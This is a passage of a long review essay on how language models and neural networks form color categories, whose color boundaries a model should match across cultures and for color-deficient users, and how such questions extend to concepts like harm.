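Imel and Zaslavsky repeated the color experiment with four models that had done well in their English naming test: Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. Each chain had a vocabulary of either 14 words or two to six, and the chains with smaller vocabularies started from the same random examples Xu and colleagues had given people. Each example paired a made-up word, such as "Tovo" or "Feglu", with three RGB numbers, which the prompt called "features" without mentioning color. For each new chip, the prompt also included the model's ten latest answers, as a crude substitute for short-term memory.

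All four models turned the random categories into efficient ones that were more like those of WCS languages, and came close to the IB limit after about four generations. Gemini's final systems covered roughly the same range of complexity as the WCS languages and the human chains. One of its four-word systems was closest to Mayoruna, the language that OLMo 2's English map had resembled. The other three models' final systems were at the simple end of the human range.

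Rotating Gemini's final systems made them significantly less efficient and less like WCS languages. The results for the other models were less conclusive, so their improvement may largely reflect tidier categories.

The other three models may have ended up with simpler vocabularies because they lost track of the examples they were given, which would remove distinctions whether or not the models prefer simplicity. With 14 words, the prompt contained 84 examples, and these models could not reliably repeat the names in it. Even Gemini only occasionally reached the 80% that Imel and Zaslavsky used as a standard. Smaller models did much worse. Four of them, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, ran 20 chains of two to six words, and 19 ended with one word for everything. If poor recall is the main reason for the simpler systems, models that are better at using long prompts should cover more of the human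 range.

Some of the settings also affect the results. Chains collapsed into a single word more often when Imel and Zaslavsky removed the ten latest answers from the prompt. The three open models ran at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely answers even more likely. At that setting, a 70% preference for one word becomes about 80%, which puts the models between the two kinds of learner in the table above. The chains may therefore exaggerate whatever preferences the models have.

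It is also unclear whether 13 generations were enough. Many of the models' chains became more complex as they approached the limit, then slowly became simpler while staying near it. If that drift had continued, Gemini's systems might have ended up simpler than most human languages.

### Whether the models recognized the colors

Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models do more than imitate patterns in their training data and that Gemini has a human-like bias toward efficient categories. But a model might recognize (0.74, 0.13, 0.20) as red and treat "Tovo" as another word for red. In the English test, the same models correctly named many colors from numbers that the prompt did not identify as RGB, although that prompt did ask for a color.

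A model can't look up the right answer when the words are made up, but it can still recognize the colors. Limiting it to a few words does little to solve this problem, because the model can merge English categories, as the English-speaking participants could.

Shepard circles are a better control because a model can't rely on color words for them. When Imel and Zaslavsky gave Gemini each circle's size and angle as a pair of numbers, it had trouble with the task. They then switched to pictures, and its categories became more compact over the generations. Their explanation for the trouble with numbers is that colors often appear online as numbers, whereas probably no text connects these pairs of numbers with how a circle looks.

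That explanation is plausible, but it weakens the conclusion about color. If Gemini needs to have seen numbers connected with appearances, its success with RGB numbers probably depended on what it had learned about color codes. It very likely used knowledge of color from its training data to form the categories, even if it didn't use English color words.

Gemini's categories for the circles depended on both size and angle, while those in the human chains depended on only one or the other. This finding is preliminary because the published sample has only four chains, each with four words. Still, the difference appeared in a task where neither people nor the model could rely on familiar color categories.

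A more direct test would compare each chain's final map with the same model's English map. If nearly every invented boundary matches an English one, the model may just be merging categories it already has. Imitation of English would be a much less likely explanation if the invented boundaries often run through the middle of English categories and still match other languages. Researchers could also rotate the RGB space, as Patel and Pavlick did with GPT-3, so that the colors no longer have their familiar codes.

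### Whether a preference for compact categories is enough

Even if Gemini didn't recognize the colors, its bias might simply be toward giving similar items the same name, rather than toward efficiency itself. Any learner that does this will turn random categories into compact ones, and compact categories tend to be efficient.

Imel and Zaslavsky tested one such learner, which gives each chip the name of the example with the closest RGB values. In the 14-word chains, Gemini's systems were significantly more efficient than this learner's and more like those of WCS languages, so Gemini did more than copy the nearest example. The three open models matched human languages less well than the learner did.

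However, they ran this comparison only with 14 words, the condition in which recognizing the colors would help most. English speakers' most common name for each of the 330 chips also comes from a set of 14, so Gemini could have used each made-up word in place of one English word. It also had trouble recalling the examples in this condition, so its answers must have depended more on what it already knew. The same comparison with three or four words would be more convincing.

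Many of the random compact systems that Carlsson and colleagues generated were unlike any WCS language, which also suggests that compactness is not enough to make categories human-like. But those systems had randomly chosen centers, whereas the centers chosen by a learner that looks for natural clusters would depend on the irregular shape that the chips form in color space. Gong, Gao and colleagues (2019) found that artificial learners with no teacher formed categories much like those in the WCS when their color input reflected human perception (*Perceptual constraints on colours induce the universality of linguistic colour categorisation*).

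Such a learner would probably also pass the rotation test, because rotating its categories would move them away from the natural clusters. Gemini's results could therefore come from a general tendency to group similar things, combined with an accurate representation of which colors look similar. To separate this from a preference for efficiency, researchers could change how often each color comes up, which can move the most efficient boundary without changing how similar the colors look. These experiments drew examples evenly from the whole grid, so they can't show whether the models would adjust their categories to those frequencies.

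### Networks that invent their own words

A language model is always influenced by its training data, but small neural networks can start without any words, so researchers can use them to separate the effects of learning from those of communication.

Chaabouni and colleagues used a single pair of networks, which developed efficient systems that did not always look human. There was no chain of learners, so the words never had to be easy for a newcomer to learn.

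Carlsson and colleagues added the chain. In each generation, a new speaker learns from 300 color names produced by the previous speaker, and a new listener then learns to understand the new speaker. Next the two play a game in which the speaker names a chip, the listener guesses which one it was, and both adjust to improve their reward. The reward depends on the distance $d$ in CIELAB between the chip and the guess:

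$$r = e^{-0.001\,d^2}$$

A guess 10 units away earns 0.90, and one 50 units away earns 0.08. After the game, the speaker names a new sample of colors for the next generation.

With both learning and communication, the networks' systems were efficient and stayed within the range of complexity found in the WCS, even when 100 words were available. They also resembled WCS languages more closely than the random compact systems did. When Carlsson and colleagues started the chains from the 302 random systems that resembled no WCS language, the average difference from the closest WCS language fell from 0.38 to 0.25 on gNID, the version of NID for graded naming.

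Removing either part of the training made the systems match human ones less closely. Without the game, they tended to be simpler than human systems, and about 6% ended with one word for everything. Without the chain, many were more complex than any WCS language. Learning therefore leads to fewer, simpler categories, while communication leads to finer distinctions. *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* reports a similar conclusion about how words are built from reusable parts, based on simulations and experiments with people.

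The human chains do not fully fit this account, because they kept informative categories without any communication. But they ran for only 13 generations, while the networks' chains could run for up to 250, so perhaps people would also have lost more distinctions in longer chains.

The networks matched human systems better than the IB model did on the smallest vocabularies. Most of their three-word systems resembled real ones, while fewer resembled the unrealistic system that the IB model predicts. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that the real systems are slightly less efficient than the predicted one but easier for a community to reach. However, 7% of the networks' four-word systems had separate words for green and blue but no clear word for dark colors, a combination that does not occur in the WCS.

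These networks started without words, but their training included information about human perception and needs. They received colors as coordinates in CIELAB, a color space designed to approximate human perception, and their reward depended on CIELAB distance. Colors appeared at frequencies set by a need distribution inferred from human naming. The simulations show that learning and communication can produce human-like boundaries given this information, but not that networks using a different color space would find the same boundaries.

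### When speakers and listeners form private conventions

Zhang and colleagues instead started their networks with a human vocabulary, which communication could then change. The networks first learned from about 12,400 one-word color descriptions that English speakers had produced in a game, and then played a similar game with each other. The speaker had to pick a word that let the listener find the right color among three.

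Listeners found the right color 87% of the time before the networks practiced together and 94% afterward, but the categories became much less convex. One word could now cover separate patches of color with other words in between. This causes little confusion in a game with three colors, because if "green" also covers some purples, it is ambiguous only when a green and one of those purples appear together. The two networks can also adjust to each other's odd usage.

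Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, the speaker played with several listeners in turn, so that it could not rely on how one particular listener behaved. In the other, they repeated the examples of rare words in the first stage of training until each word had at least 100.

| Training | Convexity | Number of color words | Shift from human word centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 0.60 | 13.6 | 10.3 |
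| Then one listener | 0.24 | 31.8 | 39.7 |
| Then one listener, rare words repeated | 0.22 | 39.0 | 35.1 |
| Then 30 listeners | 0.31 | 21.7 | 49.2 |
| Then 30 listeners, rare words repeated | 0.37 | 29.7 | 37.7 |
| People | 0.32 | 49 | – |

Repeating rare words made the categories more convex with 30 listeners but not with one. Zhang and colleagues consider the results of combining the two remedies the most human-like overall, because they balance convexity with a reasonably large vocabulary.

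That conclusion is doubtful for category boundaries, as the last column of the table shows. The column gives the average CIELAB distance between the center of a word's category in the networks and the center of the same word's category in people. Even with both remedies, the distance is 37.7, more than four times the 8 units at which people can comfortably tell two colors apart. The networks' categories had become about as convex as human ones, but many were in a different part of color space. They were closest to English speakers' categories when the networks had learned only from human examples and had not yet begun to communicate with each other.

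## Which population's boundaries a model should match

Measuring whose color boundaries a model matches can't settle whose it should match, because that depends on what people want to use the words for. A model that closely matches American English boundaries will probably be easy for Americans to understand, but that gives a Greek speaker no reason to accept those boundaries. A poor match with one population isn't necessarily a fault either, since the model may match the boundaries of the person talking to it.

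If developers don't consider whose boundaries a model should match, its boundaries will tend to match those of the people who wrote most of its training data.

### Whose judgments models reflect

There are signs of a Western default for color. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave nearly identical RGB values for "blue" in every language. However, most research on population bias is about values and social judgments.

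*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT to World Values Survey questions, sampled 1,000 times each, with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay and furthest from those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 countries with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, similarity to GPT fell as that distance grew, with a correlation of −0.70.

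One of their tests is closer to color naming because it asks which things belong together. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", some people pair hair with beard because they are the same kind of thing, and others pair hair with shampoo because they are used together. GPT's pairings were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Even when asked how "an average person" might describe themselves, GPT favored personal traits over family ties and social roles, as Westerners do and most people do not. Although GPT was closest to Americans, it fell outside the human range on some dimensions of the survey, so it was not a good copy of them.

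Newer models show a similar bias. For *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage, on behalf of users from ten countries. Two other language models rated the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the same countries, with the largest gap, 1.85 points, in Nigeria. In Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than the survey answers, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes in the training data.

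The exact sizes of these gaps mean little, because a survey answer about divorce and a rating of advice on arranged marriage are not on the same scale. The stereotype explanation for Japan is also doubtful. Japan had the most individualist survey score of the ten countries, so a model that gave everyone the same moderately individualist advice would look too individualist in Nigeria and too collectivist in Japan. The models did adjust to the user's country, but perhaps not by enough.

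With the stated country held constant, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist, and had no clear effect on GPT-5.4's. This result is more useful for color because it means users can't rely on getting a community's judgments by writing in its language.

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that models answering survey questions as a "typical person" land among the Catholic European countries on a standard map of cultural values. Even when told which country to represent, they fall short of that country's position, and their answers vary much less than people's do. The psychology news site PsyPost describes another study in which models' estimates of people's moral values were least accurate for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa.

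This evidence makes a Western default the reasonable guess for any language in which nobody has tested a model's color naming, but it doesn't prove that color boundaries have the same bias. Training that rewards particular kinds of advice could change a model's values without affecting which chips it calls green, and color categories vary less across cultures than opinions about marriage do.

### The candidates

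The most natural target is the community that speaks the user's language. Color words are useful only because speakers roughly agree on them, and someone who asks a question in Greek presumably wants words that other Greek speakers will understand. But a language doesn't reliably identify a single population. English speakers in the United States, India and Nigeria may not share boundaries, and even in a fairly uniform community, some people divide colors differently.

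Averaging color boundaries across all people would avoid favoring any one community, which has some appeal for a system used worldwide, but the result would depend on how the average is weighted. More than half of the WCS languages have a word covering both green and blue, so giving each language equal weight could remove the boundary between them. Weighting by number of speakers would instead let a few very large languages dominate. Worse, the resulting color categories might be ones that nobody uses.

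A more modest version keeps only the features that most languages share. This works well for ordinary words. When Mylonas and colleagues asked bilingual speakers to rate translations of color names from 0 to 1, basic terms averaged 0.98 and other names 0.71. When a model has no information about its audience, it could reasonably stick to colors near the centers of the common categories. However, languages mostly share only those centers, so this approach helps least with the chips people disagree about.

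Experts could also define the boundaries in a standard. The ISCC-NBS dictionary, for example, assigns thousands of English color names to regions of the Munsell system so that different industries can use them consistently. Such a standard is public and stable, and anyone can check an answer against it. But it is a bad choice for conversation, because people have not learned it and a model that followed it would confuse them. Mylonas and colleagues also point out that the dictionary's vocabulary is ad hoc.

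At the other extreme, a model could adopt the boundaries of whoever is using it. An English speaker who consistently separates teal from green and blue would then get a model that does the same, even if most English speakers don't. This preserves individual differences that a community map hides, but people mostly use color words to communicate with others. Someone writing a product description needs to know what customers will call the color, and a model that repeats the writer's own habits can't provide that.

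### Why averages can mislead

Suppose twelve chips run in a row from green to blue. Half of all languages put the boundary after chip 3, and the other half put it after chip 9. A model with its boundary after chip 6 differs from the first group on chips 4 to 6 and from the second group on chips 7 to 9, an average of 3 chips. A model that matches the first group differs from it on no chips and from the second group on 6, so its average is also 3.

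The average therefore can't tell the two models apart, although the first matches nobody and the second matches half of the languages perfectly. In fact, if the boundary falls after chip $b$, anywhere from 3 to 9, the average disagreement is

$$\tfrac12(b-3) + \tfrac12(9-b) = 3$$

Other scores do distinguish the models, but they don't agree on which is better:

| Model's boundary | Average disagreement (chips) | Average squared disagreement | Average ARI |
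|---|---|---|---|
| After chip 6 | 3 | 9 | 0.20 |
| After chip 3 | 3 | 18 | 0.44 |

A score based on squared errors, where lower is better, penalizes large errors and so favors the compromise, which is slightly wrong for everyone. The adjusted Rand index favors the copy, which is completely right for half of the people. Researchers who pick one of these scores for technical reasons are also deciding, perhaps without noticing, which of these outcomes is better.

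Graded naming doesn't solve the problem. A third model could call each of chips 4 to 9 "green" half the time and "blue" half the time. Its proportions would match the pooled data exactly, giving a Jensen–Shannon divergence of zero. But it would still disagree with every individual listener on 3 chips on average, and it would sometimes give the same chip different names.

The simplest precaution is to report a separate score for each population. The model that copies the first group would then score very well on some languages and very badly on others, and readers could judge whether that is acceptable.

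### Why efficiency cannot choose

The theory of efficient communication doesn't break the tie, even though its standard doesn't come from any one culture. The two groups' systems are mirror images, so they are equally efficient when the chips are evenly spaced and equally needed. If accuracy matters enough, the best two-word system has its boundary in the middle, where no language in the example puts it.

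That system would also be less useful than its score suggests, because the information bottleneck model assumes that the listener knows how the speaker uses words. If an AI model with its boundary after chip 6 uses "green" with someone from the first group, that person will look among chips 1 to 3 and miss the intended chip whenever it is 4, 5 or 6, a quarter of all the chips. Communication would improve if the AI model switched to the listener's boundary, even though that boundary is less efficient.

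Real languages pose the same difficulty because, as Carlsson and colleagues note, they can be simple and informative in different ways. Calculating the most efficient system also requires choosing whose need for each color counts. The theory can rule out badly organized categories, which would be useful for a language with little data, but many populations' systems are consistent with it.

### Predicting the listener

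A model doesn't have to adopt one set of boundaries. It could instead know many naming systems and predict how the person it is talking to will understand a word. To describe a color $c$, it would choose the word $w$ that maximizes

$$\sum_g P(g)\,P_g(c|w)$$

Here $g$ is a naming system the listener might have, $P(g)$ is the probability that the listener has it, and $P_g(c|w)$ is the probability that someone with that system would pick the right color $c$ after hearing the word $w$.

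In the twelve-chip example, a model that knows the listener's group can match them on every chip. If it picks the correct group with probability $p$ and uses the boundary of the group it picks, it disagrees with the listener on $6(1-p)$ chips on average. Picking a group at random gives 3 again. The model could also ask the listener to name chip 6. If people give the other group's answer only 10% of the time, a single reply raises $p$ to 0.9 and cuts the average disagreement to 0.6 chips.

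Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, defend a similar view of concepts in general. They argue that people and AI systems need shared concepts before they can align on values, and that shared concepts come partly from conversation. Two people may picture different apples when they hear the word, but if one says she means a green one, the other adjusts at once. Rane and colleagues want AI systems to be able to adjust in the same way.

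This seems to me the best answer for conversation, but it is also the hardest to carry out. The model needs good data on many naming systems, and it has very little for most small languages. It also has to estimate $P(g)$, and guessing a person's color boundaries from their nationality could easily turn into stereotyping. What the person has already said about colors is better evidence. A prediction about one listener also doesn't help with a poster or web page that thousands of people will read.

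Current models may not be ready to match how much a population disagrees. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave models and people in five countries situations in which a cultural norm conflicts with a personal preference, such as whether to wait for the host before eating. Models could match the choice that most people made, but not how divided people were. The best correlation with human response patterns was only 0.24. A model with that weakness would give the usual name for a borderline color chip but misjudge how many people call it something else.

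When a model has no information about its listener, it can still sensibly base its first estimate of $P(g)$ on the language community, then correct that estimate during the conversation.

### Hard cases for the language community

People within a community disagree even when they know its culture. In Borah and colleagues' study, people agreed least when judging situations set in their own country. Perhaps outsiders rely on a simple idea of the local norm, while locals know the exceptions. Color naming also varies among speakers of the same language, as the American English motifs show. A model meant to match a community should therefore match the spread of names people use, as well as the most common one.

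When people speak several languages, it is unclear which community's boundaries a model should match. In the experiment by Toganas and colleagues at a university in Kazakhstan, about 71% of the answers were in Russian, 22% in English and 6% in Kazakh, and a few answers mixed languages. A model that treated each answer's language as a separate population would split up people who talk to each other every day.

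The Tsimane' bilinguals present a different problem, because they have changed what words in their own language mean. Edward Gibson, one of the researchers, told MIT News that they are still primarily Tsimane' speakers, so their usage isn't just a foreigner's mistake. But if a model used "yụshñus" only for blue, as bilinguals tend to, a villager who speaks only Tsimane' could take it to mean green. A model would probably learn the bilinguals' usage, since people in town who know Spanish are more likely to write online. It might then match what the community writes but mislead most of the community's older or more rural members.

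When a language's color boundaries are changing, choosing a population to match includes choosing a generation. Nafaanra stayed close to the efficiency limit as its color naming changed, so efficiency would not have been a reason to prefer either the older system or the newer one. A model trained on texts written over many years could blend the two. For most purposes it should follow living speakers, but someone reading an old letter needs to know what a color word meant to the person who wrote it.

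### Color vision deficiency

Red-green color vision deficiency affects about 8% of men and 0.5% of women, according to *Recognition Memory for Colored and Black-and-White Scenes*. Many of these people draw color boundaries in unusual places. In *Variability and systematic differences in normal, protan, and deutan color naming*, Nagy, Németh and colleagues (2014) asked 107 color-deficient men and 31 people with normal color vision to name nearly pure spectral lights in Hungarian. The color-deficient men used "green", "yellow" and "orange" for wider ranges of light and "red" for a narrower one. In *Perception of color emotions for single colors in red-green defective observers*, most people with normal vision called cyan samples blue, while more than half of the color-deficient observers called them green, except when the samples were dark.

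The term "red-green color blindness" poorly describes which colors people with the condition confuse. Moreira, Lillo and Álvaro (2021), in *"Red-Green" or "Brown-Green" Dichromats?*, analyzed how 17 men with only two working types of cone matched 102 color samples to the eleven basic color terms in Spanish. Only 13 of the 55 possible pairs of terms gave them considerable difficulty, and red and green was not one of them. The hardest pairs were brown and green, and blue and purple. A separate group of 31 such men estimated their own difficulties quite accurately, though they exaggerated the worst ones.

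A model should match the language community's boundaries rather than the individual user's when the user wants to know what other people see. Someone who asks an app whether his trousers are brown or green already knows how they look to him. He wants the word his colleagues would use.

When he is the one describing a color, the model should use his boundaries instead. In earlier work that Moreira and colleagues summarize, men lacking the long-wave cone were asked to pick out greens. Only 46% of their choices were colors that people with normal vision also called green, and 30% were browns. If such a user asks an assistant to find "the green folder", the assistant should consider the brown one too. If it needs him to click a green button that is beside a brown one, it should identify the button by position or label rather than color. The same person thus needs the community's boundaries for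 one request and his own for the next, so the model must keep track of who has to understand the word.

### Shopping, translation and safety signs

When a buyer asks "Is this dress blue?", a model should answer according to what the buyer means by blue, even if the seller's label differs, because the buyer has to live with the color. But to find the dress, the model also needs the color names used in the trade. Yerkin and colleagues sorted color names from cosmetics, Crayola products and cars into 86 regions of color space. The cosmetics names covered 48 regions, concentrated in reds and oranges, and the car names covered 40, concentrated in blues, blacks and grays. They conclude that separate vocabularies suit these fields better than a universal one. That is plausible for search, but marketing names are a poor standard for describing a product honestly.

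Mylonas and colleagues warn that an online shop could translate a color name correctly and still leave customers expecting the wrong color. For example, English "blue" could be either the lighter "galazio" or the darker "ble" in Greek. A translator has to use the writer's boundaries to work out which color was meant and the reader's boundaries to choose a word. A model can use a photograph to decide, but without one it may have to ask or accept some vagueness.

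Going from a small vocabulary to a large one is harder. A translator who turns Himba "burou" into "navy blue" adds information the speaker never gave. In the other direction, "navy blue", "teal" and "turquoise" all become "burou", and the distinctions are lost unless the translator adds a description. Better knowledge of color boundaries can't prevent either problem, but it can help the translator anticipate them.

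Safety signs are the strongest case for an expert standard. The people who make, inspect and obey a sign may speak different languages, and an inspector needs measured color limits, rather than everyday color names, to decide whether a faded red panel is still red enough. A model that checks signs should apply the official limits even where local speakers would put the boundary elsewhere. If it has to explain a sign to a visitor, it should use the visitor's color words and not rely on color alone, since some visitors will have a color vision deficiency.

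### Could models pull small languages toward English?

So far this section has treated each population's boundaries as fixed. But people may change how they speak after using a model, and a Western default could then spread. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes a cycle in which model output narrows toward the norms of English-speaking and wealthier populations, and people then absorb it into their own language.

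Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, work out the mathematics for writing style. Each writer $i$ has a preferred style $r_i$, and the shared model has a style $q$. Both are lists of how often each feature appears. Writers gradually move toward a mixture of the two,

$$p_i = (1-\lambda)\,r_i + \lambda q$$

where $\lambda$ is the pressure to conform, from 0 to 1. If $\lambda$ is the same for everyone, any difference between two writers shrinks to a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its original size. Retraining the model on what the writers produce doesn't change that fraction. It only moves the norm, which settles at the average of the preferred styles, weighted by how much each writer contributes to the training data.

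The same equations show why a small language's color boundaries would shift more. Suppose speakers of a large language always mark a certain color distinction and speakers of a small one never do. The large language supplies 99% of the training data, and $\lambda$ is 0.3. The shared norm is then to mark the distinction 99% of the time. Speakers of the large language go from marking it 100% of the time to 99.7%, while speakers of the small language go from 0% to 29.7%. This assumes that a model's habits carry over from one language to another and that people imitate them, and the value of $\lambda$ is invented.

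There is some evidence for each assumption, though none of it concerns color. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) cites work showing that stereotypes encoded in English can carry over into a multilingual model's other languages, especially those least like English. The evidence on imitation comes from *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), in which 118 people in India and the United States wrote about culturally familiar topics with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions saved the American participants more effort than the Indian participants, and moved the Indian participants toward Western ways of writing. Because the experiment was controlled, the suggestions very likely caused the shift. But accepting a suggested phrase is easy, and the experiment doesn't show that anyone wrote or thought differently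 afterward.

A language's written record can also change without any change in how its speakers use it. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reports that volunteers who work on Wikipedia in four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. If those translations carry over English color distinctions, later models trained on them will learn a version of the language that its speakers may not use. This doesn't affect Himba, which has no Wikipedia. The languages most exposed are probably those with enough online presence for people to use AI in them but too little original text to outweigh the translations.

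The closest evidence on color boundaries themselves is the new boundary that Tsimane' bilinguals draw between green and blue. A chatbot may not have the same effect as a second language and life in a Spanish-speaking town. Color naming can also converge without AI, as it probably did among the online speakers of 22 languages, so any before-and-after study would need a comparison group that did not use a model.

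A direct test would record how speakers of a smaller language name the chips, randomly give some of them an AI assistant in that language for several months, and then repeat the naming task with everyone. If the assistant affects how people name colors, its users' boundaries should move toward the assistant's more than the other group's do.

Such a shift could have benefits. The Tsimane' bilinguals' color words became more informative, and Thejaswi and colleagues accept that shared conventions can make language clearer. But in their mathematical model, people can conform more than is good for the group, because each person benefits from being easily understood and ignores what others lose when variety disappears. Matching each language's community would protect differences between languages but could still reduce differences among speakers of the same language, since they would all hear the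 same typical boundaries. In the same model, assistants that adapt to each user can preserve more of that variety, which is another reason to predict the listener rather than match an average.

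## How far the color results carry to other concepts

Concepts such as harm, consent and fairness also have boundaries, and these can matter far more than the boundary between green and blue. If a user tells an AI system to do no harm, it can follow the instruction correctly only if it and the user count the same things as harm. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues mention a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian crossing the road outside a crosswalk. In their view, the software had no concept of people crossing anywhere but at a crosswalk.

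A small difference in a boundary can also matter more here than in a naming test. Suppose an assistant can choose among plans numbered 1 to 10, where each plan is more effective than the one before it but has worse side effects. The user counts plans 6 to 10 as harmful, while the assistant counts only plans 7 to 10, so they agree on nine of the ten. But if the assistant picks the most effective plan that it classifies as harmless, it will always pick plan 6, the only one they disagree about.

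### Working out what someone wants

Inverse reinforcement learning is one way for a machine to learn people's values. The machine infers a reward function from a person's behavior, which gives each outcome a number for how much the person values it. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, show how this can fail when the machine assumes that the person understands the situation the same way the machine does.

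In one example, Alice wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. The building is unlocked, but she doesn't know that, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

The standard method calculates how probable each reward function is, given the person's path $\zeta$:

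$$P(R\mid\zeta) \propto P(\zeta\mid R,T)\,P(R)$$

Here $T$ describes what each action really leads to, and the method assumes that the person plans with it. Rane and colleagues replace it with the person's own simplified picture of the situation, $\tilde T$, which they call a construal. The observer then has to infer both unknowns together:

$$P(R,\tilde T\mid\zeta) \propto P(\zeta\mid R,\tilde T)\,P(R,\tilde T)$$

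Suppose, using invented numbers, that we watch Alice on three days. On the first day she can reach the bakery from the street, and she goes there. On the other two days the only way into the bakery is through the unlocked building, and she goes to the restaurant. Assume that when she thinks she can reach both places, she picks her favorite 90% of the time. Before watching her, we consider either preference equally likely, and we think she is as likely to know about the building as not. An observer who assumes she knows will conclude there is a 10% chance that the bakery is her favorite, while one who considers both possibilities will conclude the chance is 83%.

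Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how far apart the two learners' performance on the real task can be:

$$\text{gap} \le \frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\big\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\rVert_1$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value, and the last term is the biggest difference between what an action $a$ in a situation $s$ leads to and what the person expects. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 90 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 9,900 when it is 0.99, so the same misunderstanding can do far more harm when the distant future matters. The formula gives a worst case, not an estimate of the likely result.

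They then tested whether people reason this way. A hundred participants watched replays of four simulated walkers crossing grids with two goals and some easily missed shortcuts. The participants judged whether each walker knew about the shortcuts and which goal the walker preferred. In three cases, 98% or 99% identified the preferred goal correctly. In the hard case, which resembles Alice's, 70% did, while the standard method produced the wrong answer with high confidence.

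People's judgments of preference correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and 0.76 with the standard one, but each correlation is based on only four cases. The instructions also told participants that walkers might not notice the shortcuts. An observer in ordinary life would have to think of that explanation without being told.

A more important limitation is that Alice and the observer agree about what a bakery is. Alice is missing a fact about a door, so the example does not show what happens when two people draw a concept's boundary in different places. Extending the method to harm would also be difficult. Someone who carries out plan 6 may not consider it harmful, or may think the benefit is worth the harm, and their choice alone does not show which.

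*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that a reward function loses the hierarchical structure of values by reducing them to a single number. On this view, a learner could have the right concept of harm and still misjudge how harm relates to the person's other values.

### What color has and harm lacks

Researchers can use CIELAB to calculate how different two color chips look before they ask anyone to name them, but harm has no equivalent measure. The nearest substitute is to ask people how similar two acts are. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) did this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, using 50 short descriptions such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office." But people may judge two acts similar partly because they consider both wrong. A similarity space built from their judgments would then already contain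 some of the boundary that researchers want to explain.

Shared biology also constrains concepts like harm, consent and fairness less than it constrains color. Most people have the same three types of cone cells, which limits how differently they can see a color chip. Pain may give people a similar basis for some kinds of harm, but consent and fairness depend heavily on rules about age, property and authority that communities make for themselves. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that even people with shared experience often have different notions of love or democracy.

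Collecting the data would be much harder too. Researchers can show someone a color chip without explaining it, but for a case of consent they would have to describe who knew what, who could refuse and what would have happened if someone had refused. Ten such yes-or-no features would produce 1,024 combinations, about three times the number of chips on the WCS grid, and people might disagree about which ten features to use.

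The analogy with color is weakest when people have a stake in where the boundary falls. Hardly anyone gains if green extends one color chip further into blue. But whether a court counts an act as harm can decide who pays or goes to prison, so people try to move that boundary. Rane and colleagues describe the legal system as periodically redefining, case by case, how values apply in practice. A model trained on the most common answer would reproduce one side's position in ongoing disputes.

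Choosing whose boundaries a model should use is harder for harm than for color. The listener's boundaries often work well for describing a color. But the user giving an instruction may not be the person who gets hurt, and in that case adopting the user's boundaries for harm could be the wrong choice.

### Efficiency beyond color

Researchers have applied the theory of efficient communication to other kinds of words. For each new domain, they have to specify a space of meanings and how often people need to express each one.

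Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding*, tested the efficient-coding account on names for 192 household containers, such as bottles and boxes. Containers have no standard perceptual space, so the researchers built one from how 65 Dutch speakers had sorted pictures of them into piles. Naming by monolingual Dutch and French speakers came within 0.16 and 0.18 bits, respectively, of the information bottleneck (IB) limit, about as close as color naming does. Both languages differed from their optimal systems by only 0.11 on gNID.

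The comparison with chance was easier to pass than the rotation test for color, because randomly reassigning the containers breaks up any sensible grouping. The theory also failed to predict a difference between French and Dutch. The optimal systems for both languages separate "bouteille" from "flacon", as French does, but Dutch naming does not follow this pattern.

The theory's predictions can depend heavily on how researchers define the space of meanings, as they do for pronouns. Many languages use the same word for "you and I" as for other groups that include the speaker, as English does with "we". No known language uses its word for "you" or "they" to mean "you and I". When Zaslavsky, Maldonado and Culbertson gave all the features of a pronoun's meaning equal weight in *Let's talk (efficiently) about us* (2021), systems that do this looked as efficient as real ones. The theory favored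 the real systems only after the researchers gave the speaker 16 times as much weight as the person addressed.

They did have independent reasons to expect such a self-centered bias, and the results held when they varied the weight from 4 to 20. But they set the weights by hand, and someone modeling harm would also have to choose weights, with much less evidence to guide the choice. Giving physical injury more weight than lost money, for example, could move the most efficient boundary, and people disagree about harm partly because they disagree about how much weight each deserves.

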